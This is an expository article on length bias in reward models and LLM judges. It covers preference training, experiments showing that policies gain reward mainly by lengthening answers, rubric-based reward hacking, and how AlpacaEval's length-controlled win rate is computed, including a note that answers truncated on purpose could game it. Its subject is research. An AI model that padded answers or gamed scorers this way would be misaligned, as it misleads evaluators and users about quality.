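# Separating length from quality in reward models and automatic evaluation

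## Why reward models and judges favor long answers

Length bias is the tendency of an automatic scorer to prefer longer answers beyond what their content warrants. A program can check the answer to a math problem but not an explanation of a disease or a summary of an article, so developers of language models rely on automatic scorers for such answers. The scorer is either a reward model, which is trained on comparisons of answers and gives each answer a numerical score, or a judge, which is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade answers. If the scorer favors length, models trained on its scores learn to write long answers, and rankings based on its judgments favor wordy models.

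### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two answers and marks one as better, which yields a preference pair: the chosen answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. The annotator may be a person, another language model, or a mechanical rule such as counting upvotes. Developers then fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to many such pairs using the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

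$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The training loss for one pair is $-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

Suppose a reward model gives a concise answer 1.2 and a padded version of the same answer 2.0. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the padded version wins is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the annotator chose the padded version, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose the concise one, the loss is 1.17, and the update pulls the two scores together. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. The formula has no term for length or any other property of the text, so the reward model can learn to use any property that helps predict the annotators' choices.

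The language model that developers then train against these scores is the policy. It starts as a copy of a reference policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on example answers. In the classic recipe, a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy toward the higher-scoring ones. The objective is

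$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using the policy's probabilities as an implicit reward.

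A judge needs no preference data of its own. A developer shows it a prompt and two answers, one from the model under test and one from a baseline, and asks which is better. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answers.

### The experiments of 2023

Several early papers noticed that answers grew longer after this kind of training, and mostly attributed it to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone. They used Llama-7B, an open model that is small by today's standards, and three public datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical StackExchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs from dialogues with synthetic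 labels. A model wrote both answers in each pair, and the rejected answer is the one the model was prompted to make unhelpful.

On WebGPT, training increased the average answer from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model gave a paragraph that covered the risk of injury, personal preference and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

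To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted both models' answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each bucket. The weighted average of those differences is the non-length reward gain, which is the improvement between answers of similar length. On WebGPT the total gain was 0.82 and the gain within buckets was 0.02, or about 2%. The exact figure is unreliable because the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets held many of both. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter, the share rose to 15%, so most of the gain still came from length. On Stack the share was 53%, but answers there began close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

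They then threw out the reward model and trained on length alone, with the reward

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

which peaks when an answer reaches a target length $L$ (156 tokens on WebGPT) and ignores what the answer is about. A panel of prompted judges compared the results with the starting model. On WebGPT the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons, and the policy trained on the learned reward won 58%. On RLCD the length-only policy came out ahead, 64% to 63%.

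| Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length buckets | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Pairs in the data where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
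| Within-prompt correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The judges may themselves have been biased toward length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. So training on length changed something besides length. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and rambling, which left more descriptive writing as the easiest way to add length; without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. If they are right, the experiment reflects worse on the reward models than on long answers, because the reward models contributed almost nothing that a word count could not.

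DPO also lengthened answers, raising the WebGPT average from 100 tokens to 164. But the bias toward length isn't built into the method; it depends on which answers are preferred in the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness comparisons, and its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often the safest answer. PPO against that model did not lengthen answers.

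### How a small preference becomes a large one

The length imbalance in the data is slight. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest length difference between chosen and rejected answers in human preference data. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. Changes to the PPO step shortened answers without altering this pattern, so Singhal and colleagues looked at how the reward model learned.

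Researchers tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned little from them. When the model strongly favored one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not the annotator had preferred it. A minority of easy pairs in which the longer answer won seems to have shaped how the model scored the rest. The reward model trained on WebGPT data predicted 61.5% of held-out choices, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

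Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found a similar gap between people and newer reward models. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For length, the models they tested picked the padded answer 60.1% of the time.

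Training the policy then multiplies whatever the reward model has picked up. The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, reweighted by an exponential of its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to the average of any bounded property $g$ of the answers. Their interest was flattery, but token count under a length cap qualifies too:

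$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is over answers that the reference policy would give to a single prompt. If the longer answers get more exponential weight, the trained policy writes longer answers. Shapira and colleagues prove a corresponding result for best-of-N selection, where an answer's weight depends on its rank among the candidates and increases more steeply with rank as N rises.

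The numbers from WebGPT show how strong the effect can be. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are long and half are short, and that the reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of $\ln(0.557/0.443) \approx 0.229$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes the long answer 55.7% of the time, the same rate as in the data. With the penalty of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, the odds of a long answer go up by a factor of $e^{0.229/0.04} \approx 306$, and the optimal policy writes the long answer 99.7% of the time. Best-of-8 selection has nearly the same effect, since it selects a short answer only if all eight samples are short, a chance of 1 in 256. This example is simplified, because real training runs stop before the optimum and real reward models respond to more than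 length, but it explains how annotators who lean slightly toward longer answers can end up with a model that almost always writes them.

### Length bias in current reward models and judges

Developers have since curated their preference data against verbosity, and not all reward models now favor long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, on grade-school math. They paired each incorrect solution with a correct one, and then with a wordier rewrite of that correct solution, roughly 480 words against 170. A model indifferent to length would pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. An older DeBERTa-based model from 2023 picked the concise correct solution 49.5% of the time and the wordy one 83.7% of the time. The four newer models picked the correct solution less often when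 it was wordy. For one from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so it often scored a shorter wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

This seems to conflict with *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, in which Cai, Zhu and colleagues report that reward models consistently score longer answers higher across datasets and base models. The most likely explanation is a difference in training data. Cai and colleagues describe standard Bradley-Terry training, while the newer models in the math test were trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity. The result also depends on how the correlation between score and length is measured. On a broad benchmark, Fein and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 even for the newer models when all answers to all prompts were pooled. Pooling also picks up differences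 between prompts, because some questions call for answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlations for all five models lay between −0.06 and +0.17.

Judges differ just as much in how strongly they favor length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter answer, at −0.12.

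In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, even though winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had to meet the same length budget, the figure dropped to 57%. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win.

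By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found verbosity bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it audited on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions, but it warns against generalizing from its single rubric and single measure of length difference. The warning seems right, because GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest score in that audit at only 0.010, was also one of the four judges in the news study, where every judge's verdicts correlated with length. A judge's length bias evidently varies from task to task.

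Replacing a single overall score with a checklist doesn't remove the pressure toward long answers either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a language model checks each answer against a list of weighted criteria. In the lists they analyzed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and answers grew much longer over training. In a medical run with a strong checker, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges from the same three model families without the checklist preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points and conciseness fell by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the link between the weighting and the longer answers is a correlation, but it could arise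 because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could be bloated.

### Length as a sign of content

An answer needs more words to cover an exception, show a missing step or give a source, so a developer can't treat length as pure noise and subtract it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove the bias, acknowledges that people often favor detailed answers and that the right correlation between score and length may not be zero. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, say that surface features in general are hard to remove cleanly because they are partly informative about quality.

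Three of Soumik's five judges favored padded answers. But when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so that the extra words carried real content, all five picked the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. Penalizing every long answer enough to remove the preference for padding could easily make the judges worse at choosing complete answers over cut-off ones. Padding is even harder to distinguish from useful content in preference data, which records that an annotator chose the longer answer but not whether the extra sentences were the reason.

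## What it means to judge quality with length held fixed

Length control means estimating how a judge or reward model would compare two answers if they were the same length. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, framed length control as a causal question, asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. That win rate can't be observed from the answers the model actually wrote, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how length and content are related.

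### Direct and indirect effects

A model can win more comparisons by writing better answers or by writing longer ones. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable that the choice of model affects and that in turn affects the verdict. The total effect of the model on the verdict includes the effect through length, while the direct effect excludes it.

Let $Y(a,\ell)$ be the probability that the judge prefers an answer of length $\ell$ by model $a$ to the baseline's actual answer, and let $L_a$ be the length that model $a$ chooses. For a tested model $m$ and a baseline $b$,

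$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(m,L_m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(b,L_b)]}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(m,L_b)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(b,L_b)]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(m,L_m)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(m,L_b)]}_{\text{effect through length}}$$

The baseline wins half the time against itself, so the total effect is the ordinary win rate minus 50 points. If a model wins 60% of comparisons and would win 53% at the baseline's length, its total effect is 10 points, of which 3 are direct and 7 come through length. Statisticians call the direct part a natural direct effect, because it holds the mediator, here length, at whatever value it takes under the baseline. A controlled direct effect instead holds the mediator at one fixed value. Dubois and colleagues draw on methods for estimating controlled direct effects, and use a regression to predict the verdict for a length difference of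 zero.

The direct effect differs from quality because it still includes the judge's preference for flattery or bullet points, while the effect through length includes the value of any exceptions or missing steps that the extra words supplied. For this reason, Lamparth and colleagues treat length as a partial mediator. It contributes to quality through comprehensiveness, but it also varies with hedging and flattery.

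$Y(m,L_b)$ is also ambiguous, because there are several ways to get a shorter answer from a wordy model. A researcher could cut off the end, have an editor condense the text, or tell the model to be brief from the start, and these would produce different texts and perhaps different verdicts. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, regard some ambiguity of this kind as unavoidable. They also point out that adding an attribute to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. This seems likely for length, since shortening may delete something the reader needs, while lengthening may add only filler.

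### Padding and substance

Suppose someone asks how to remove the pedals from a bicycle, and a reward model scores three answers:

- **Short (25 tokens, score 1.0):** Fit a 15 mm wrench to the axle and turn it counterclockwise.
- **Complete (75 tokens, score 2.0):** The same instruction, plus a warning that the left pedal has a reversed thread and loosens clockwise, and advice to cover the chainring teeth before pushing hard.
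- **Padded (75 tokens, score 2.0):** The same instruction, plus remarks that pedals are an important part of any bicycle and that the right tool makes every job easier.

The short answer would lead the reader to tighten the left pedal. The padded answer has the same fault.

A penalty of $c$ per token lowers the scores of the complete and padded answers by $75c$ each and the score of the short answer by $25c$. If $c$ is below 0.02, both long answers still score higher than the short one, and if it is above 0.02, both score lower. No value of $c$ puts the complete answer first and the padded answer last. A more elaborate curve wouldn't help, because any correction that depends only on token count subtracts the same amount from two answers of equal length. If the reward model had scored the complete answer higher than the padded one, the correction would preserve that gap, but it can't create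 a gap between equal scores.

Judges can make this distinction in at least some cases. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide answer quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measure with conditional entropy and which tends to grow with length. They had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Answers pasted three times lost more often than they won, and so did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to cover the topic thoroughly won 65.8% of the time, and concise ones won 16.0%. GPT-4 was clearly not choosing by length alone, but repetition is easy to spot, so this doesn't rule out a bias toward subtler filler.

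Hu and colleagues also ran ten reward models on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, which received average scores of 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09. They present these scores as evidence of length bias. But their human raters ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order. Compared with the ordinary answers, the raters preferred the concise ones 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6% of the time. The reward models may still have overvalued length, but that ranking alone doesn't show that they did.

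Correcting for length without regard to content can make a reward model less accurate. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet retrained a reward model after giving less weight to training pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and more weight to pairs in which the rejected answer was longer. Accuracy rose on a set of hard pairs but fell by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. Their own reweighting method, which uses more than length, lowered accuracy on that benchmark by 1.5 points in the same run. They did not tune the length-only version, so a milder reweighting might have lowered accuracy less.

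### Measures of length dependence

Researchers use several measures of how much scores depend on length, and the results can disagree.

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | Correlate score with length across all answers to all prompts |
| Within-prompt correlation | Correlate score with length among several answers to one prompt, then average over prompts |
| Split accuracy | Find how often the scorer picks the preferred answer, separately for pairs where that answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter |
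| Gameability | Compare a model's win rates when it receives instructions to be brief, no such instruction, and instructions to be detailed |
| Matched-length win rate | Compare each answer with a baseline answer of similar length |
| Score-length curve | Plot a quality score against average answer length for several versions of a policy |

Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter exposes scorers that do well only because longer answers are usually preferred. On the WebGPT data, always picking the longer answer is right more than half the time, but its accuracy is 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A smaller gap is harder to interpret, because one group may be more difficult to judge.

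Gameability was high in the original AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues told models either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be concise while keeping all necessary information. The baseline model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise, 50.0% with neither instruction and 64.3% when told to give detail. Claude 2.1's win rate rose from 9.2% to 15.7% to 24.4% across the same conditions. Dubois and colleagues summarize gameability as the normalized standard deviation across the three conditions, which was 25%. The ideal value is probably above zero, because asking for detail can produce answers that people prefer, as it did in the study by Hu and colleagues.

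Hu and colleagues computed a matched-length win rate by having GPT-4 write five baseline answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, in ranges from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and comparing each tested answer with the baseline from the same range. DPO raised the win rate of TÜLU 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, by 7.0 points on this measure, compared with 8.3 points against the ordinary baseline, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from length. But the ranges are wide, so a 390-word answer can be compared with one of 210 words. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a given length may change its quality. If a model pads its answers to 900 words, they are compared with baselines that GPT-4 had to make at least 800 words long, so some of the padding may go unpenalized.

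Score-length curves are useful because two policies rarely have the same average length. If the policy with shorter answers scores higher, length can't explain its advantage. The length-only policy of Singhal and colleagues, for example, gave shorter answers than longest-of-eight selection but scored higher. Usually the longer policy also scores higher, and a single point for each method doesn't show which is better. A researcher can then train several versions of each with different length penalties and compare the curves where their lengths overlap.

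### When pooled correlation misleads

Pooling outputs from many prompts to correlate reward with length mixes differences between answers to the same prompt with differences between prompts. Pooled correlation is the easiest measure to compute, and early work often relied on it. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for example, Shen, Zheng and colleagues plotted reward against length for 4,000 outputs and found a strong correlation.

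Take two prompts with two answers each. Prompt A has a simple question and prompt B needs a long reply.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus 0.0002 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 800 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Prompt B, longer | 900 | 1 | 0.82 |

Within each prompt, 100 extra tokens add 1 to the reward, a slope of 0.01 per token. A straight line fitted to all four answers has a slope of only 0.0002. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within prompts and the slope between the prompts' averages, with weights given by how much length varies at each level. Here 98% of the variation in length lies between the prompts, whose average rewards are equal:

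$$0.02 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.0002$$

Subtracting the fitted line makes the pooled correlation exactly zero, but the slope within each prompt falls only from 0.01 to 0.0098, and the within-prompt correlation is still 1. Best-of-N selection and policy training both compare answers to the same prompt, so the correction would have almost no effect on either.

The pooled slope also depends on each prompt's average reward, which training leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from both of prompt B's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but it changes the pooled slope from 0.0002 to −0.0012. Subtracting the new fitted line from the rewards would raise the within-prompt slope to 0.0112, making the length bias slightly worse. Centering scores and lengths within each prompt before fitting, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem.

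The scores from real reward models vary a lot between prompts. In *Poolwise* (2026), which studies the use of reward models across prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 26% to 55% of the reward variance that remained after controlling for features of the answer's text. Lamparth and colleagues found the same mismatch as in the example when they tested a published correction that subtracts a smooth curve of reward against length. Across five reward models, the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

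Pooling different categories of prompt can also hide a relationship between length and score. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.178 between length and judges' sycophancy scores across 1,200 responses. Within categories, the correlation was as high as 0.548, and in one it was −0.163 because the most flattering responses there were short and effusive. The data don't show whether the judges were reacting to length or the longer responses contained more flattery.

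*PIKA* (2025) reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 for 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Longer answers therefore had an advantage, but the longest was still not chosen for most prompts.

### What preference data can identify

Better measures of association still don't reveal how much of a preference for long answers is due to length itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions that would let a researcher draw causal conclusions from recorded choices. Applied to length, with $c$ for the relevant content of an answer and $\ell$ for its length, the aim is to justify the equation

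$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \text{set } c_1,\ell_1,c_2,\ell_2) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \text{observe } c_1,\ell_1,c_2,\ell_2)$$

The left side describes what annotators would choose if a researcher controlled content and length separately, and the right side describes what they chose in the data. For a given prompt, the two sides are equal under four conditions:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make when shown that pair.
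- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs annotators see and which answers they prefer.
- **Latent sufficiency:** the recorded features include everything about the prompt and answers that affects the choice.
- **Latent positivity:** every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

Latent sufficiency fails if the researcher records length but not completeness. Complete answers are longer and people prefer them, so a regression that omits completeness attributes its effect to length. Unconfoundedness can fail when annotators write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialized questions, receive complex answers full of jargon, and like detail more than other users do.

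The hardest condition to meet is probably latent positivity. Complete answers usually need elaboration, so few are also succinct. To test how correlated features affect reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models on data in which they controlled the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following. They then tested the models on new pairs in which the two features were negatively correlated. Accuracy was 64.5% when the features had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation had been 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. Unlimited data could in principle have separated the features, because every combination had some chance of occurring, but more data of the same kind won't help if two features always occur together.

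A researcher can avoid some of these assumptions by changing the answers and scoring them again. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter while changing nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed typos and tidied the prose, so they rewrote each answer a second time to reverse the change in length and compared the two rewrites. One short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, its longer rewrite 0.174 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.163. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a length effect of 0.040, but comparing the two rewrites gives only 0.010.

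Reber and colleagues checked the method on a sentiment classifier whose scores should not depend on length. As they made the positive reviews in the sample longer relative to the negative ones, a simple comparison of averages showed a growing length effect, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than the simple comparison. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artifact of naive measurement.

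That conclusion holds only if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of length. The first condition is hard to meet for length, because a rewriter has to add content to make an answer longer. In the solid-state drive example, GPT-4o added explanations to the list, and some of them remained after the shortening. Newer methods make cleaner edits. On a ten-point scale, a judge gave the rewrites in *RewardExplainer* (2026) an average of 9.60 for adding an attribute and 9.32 for removing one, compared with 9.38 and 7.97 for direct rewriting. But even a perfect rewrite would show only how the scorer responds to a longer answer. To find out whether that response is a bias, researchers also need to know how much people value the same change.

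## How a length-controlled win rate is computed

Dubois and colleagues predict AlpacaEval verdicts at equal length by fitting a logistic regression with one term each for the model, the difference in length and the instruction. Leaderboards of human votes now use the same idea to control for formatting as well as length.

### What the correction has to preserve

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from the test sets of five earlier collections, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) lists as Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge, and the judge receives the two answers in random order.

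AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because they had found that people had biases similar to the judge's. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could probably gain far more from the judge's biases than from human ones.

Dubois and colleagues wanted a correction that kept win rates easy to read. The corrected rate should lie between 0% and 100%, a model compared with itself should get 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline should turn 60% into 40%. Dividing the win rate by relative answer length breaks the last property. If a model wins 60% of comparisons with answers 1.2 times as long as the baseline's, its corrected rate is $60\% / 1.2 = 50\%$ and the baseline's is $40\% \times 1.2 = 48\%$, which don't add up to 100%.

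### The regression

A logistic regression adds up several terms and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma$. The sum is the log odds of winning, so a sum of zero means an even chance. For an instruction $x$, a tested model $m$ and a baseline $b$ with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is

$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big), \qquad \Delta_x = \mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)$$

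The model term is an advantage or disadvantage that applies equally to every instruction. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ represents how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, which may be much better at coding than at other tasks. The coefficient $\psi_m$ describes how strongly the tested model's results follow that pattern. An instruction's difficulty doesn't depend on which model is tested, so it isn't part of the bias. Including it explains some variation in the verdicts and makes the other estimates more precise.

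The length term applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, to the standardized difference, which is the difference in length divided by the standard deviation of such differences. Dubois and colleagues don't subtract the average difference first, so zero means the two answers are equally long. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. It equals 0.76 for a standardized difference of 1, 0.96 for 2 and 0.995 for 3. The first standard deviation of extra length changes the log odds by $0.76\phi$, and the third by only $0.03\phi$. This shape reflects an assumption that extra length has strongly diminishing returns.

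The formula meets the two conditions on comparisons. If the baseline competes against itself, both coefficient differences and the length difference are zero, and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Swapping the model and the baseline changes the sign of the model and instruction terms, and also of the length term, because $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$. The sum therefore changes sign, and since $\sigma(-t) = 1 - \sigma(t)$, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.4. Any extra term that changes sign in this way would keep both properties, so a researcher could control for bullet points or other features by the same method.

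### Fitting the coefficients

With 128 models on the leaderboard, the regression has $3 \times 128 + 805 = 1{,}189$ coefficients, fit to 103,040 comparisons. The baseline never changes, so its coefficients can be absorbed into those of the tested models. Dubois and colleagues fit the remaining coefficients in two stages.

They first run a joint regression on all models, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. This gives each instruction a single difficulty $\gamma_x$ that all models share. They keep these difficulties and then fit $\theta_m$, $\phi_{m,b}$ and $\psi_m$ for each model separately, using only that model's 805 comparisons. If the judge gave probability $p$ to the tested model's answer, the loss for that comparison is

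$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest when the prediction $q$ equals $p$.

Fitting the models separately means that a new entry doesn't change the scores of existing entries. Re-estimating the difficulties after each new entry would make them slightly more accurate, but Dubois and colleagues decided the improvement wasn't worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

Separate fitting also gives every model its own length coefficient, even though the same judge compares all of them. The coefficient therefore reflects more than the judge's preference for length. One model's longer answers may contain more information, while another's contain only more padding. If the judge's ratings reflect this difference, the first model will get the larger coefficient, and the correction will remove more of its advantage.

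To limit overfitting, Dubois and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on four fifths of the data and checks it on the remaining fifth. They also add an $L_2$ penalty to the loss, a multiple of the squared coefficients that pulls them toward zero.

The length coefficient also gets its own weak penalty to guard against cheating. Without it, a developer could raise a model's score by cutting its answers to a few characters wherever it does badly. The short answers would lose and the full-length ones would win, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what is left over. Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty is too weak to affect the scores of models whose answers haven't been manipulated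 this way.

### Setting the length term to zero

If both answers had the same length, the length term would be zero. The length-controlled win rate is therefore

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

Take a model with a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and ignore the instruction term. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the predicted rate is

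$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.8 \times \tanh 1) = \sigma(-0.4 + 0.609) = \sigma(0.209) \approx 55.2\%$$

Without the length term, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(-0.4) \approx 40.1\%$. The model appears slightly better than the baseline at its actual length, but the regression predicts that it would lose most comparisons at equal length. If its answer had been one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the predicted rate would have been 26.7%, and the adjustment would have raised it to the same 40.1%. On the March 2024 leaderboard, for example, the adjustment raised an early GPT-4, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 23.6% to 38.1%.

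The instruction term has to stay in the calculation because the average of several probabilities differs from the probability at the average difficulty. If the instruction term is +1 on half of the instructions and −1 on the other half, the model in the example wins 64.6% of the first half and 19.8% of the second. Its length-controlled win rate is then 42.2%, whereas leaving out the term would give 40.1%.

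The fitted coefficients also predict the result between any two models on the leaderboard. If one has a model term of −0.4 and another −1.0, again without instruction terms, the first should win $\sigma(0.6) \approx 64.6\%$ of comparisons at equal length. The judge never compared their answers directly, so this prediction assumes that how models perform against the baseline also predicts how they perform against each other.

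### When the data can't separate length from the model

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the length difference varies across instructions. Suppose a model's answers are always about 500 tokens longer than the baseline's. The standard deviation of the differences is then small compared with the differences, so the standardized difference is large and its tanh is close to 1 on every instruction. Ignoring the instruction term again, the predicted log odds are approximately $\theta + \phi$, where $\theta$ stands for the whole model term, so the verdicts determine the sum but not the separate values of $\theta$ and $\phi$.

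If the model wins 59.9% of comparisons, the sum is 0.4, and all of the following coefficients fit equally well:

| Model term $\theta$ | Length coefficient $\phi$ | Predicted rate at actual lengths | Predicted rate at equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
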